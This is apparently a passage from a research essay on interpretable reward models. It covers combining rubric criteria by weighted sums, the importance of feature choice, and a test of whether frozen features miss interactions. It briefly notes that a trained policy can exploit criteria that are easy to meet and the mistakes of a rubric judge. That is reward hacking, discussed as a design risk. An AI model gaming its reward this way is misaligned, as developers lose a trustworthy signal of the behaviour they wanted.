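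*From Structure to Validity* (2026) isolates the last step better than Gunjal and colleagues did. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined, either as a flat list or level by level, with different weights. No method was consistently better, which suggests that the choice of criteria matters more. But the paper tested these methods for evaluating answers, not for training on the combined score, and it compared ways of weighting criteria rather than gates. A sum that ranks ordinary answers well may still fail once a policy learns which criteria are easiest to meet.

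### Has the hard choice only moved?

Supporters of these designs say they combine the range of a deep network with the reliability and readability of a simple function. The objection is that the difficult decision is now which features to use. Bobu and colleagues note that the features largely determine what a robot can learn, and *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up to the work on reward trees, calls the choice of features crucial.

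The objection is strongest where the features look simple. In the compositional model with GPT-3.5, helpfulness had the largest weight, and the data were people's judgements of which answer was more helpful. That one feature was almost the same as the judgement being predicted, much like "exactly four blue cells" in Binaryworld. A developer can read its weight of 0.246 but can't see how GPT-3.5 decided that an answer was helpful. Rubrics have the same problem. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells rubric writers to favour criteria about whether the parts of an answer work together over checks that it mentions certain things. This moves interactions into the criteria, where the judge has to assess them and a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes.

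Moving the choice still has advantages. A network can learn features from plentiful data, such as ordinary text or comparisons by many raters, which leaves only a few weights to learn from the scarce data about one person or task. Developers can also test a factuality scorer against known facts, but they have no such test for an overall preference. The robotics work of Merker and colleagues keeps the reward linear and allows features from any source, whether hand-made, learned or taken from a language model. These benefits depend on the features including what people care about, along with any combination of features that reverses the effect of one of them.

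A developer can check this by fitting three models to the same comparisons: a weighted sum of the frozen features, a small nonlinear model on those features, and a fully fine-tuned network. If the small nonlinear model beats the sum on new comparisons, the features interact in a way the sum misses. If only the fine-tuned network does well, the frozen features probably lack something.
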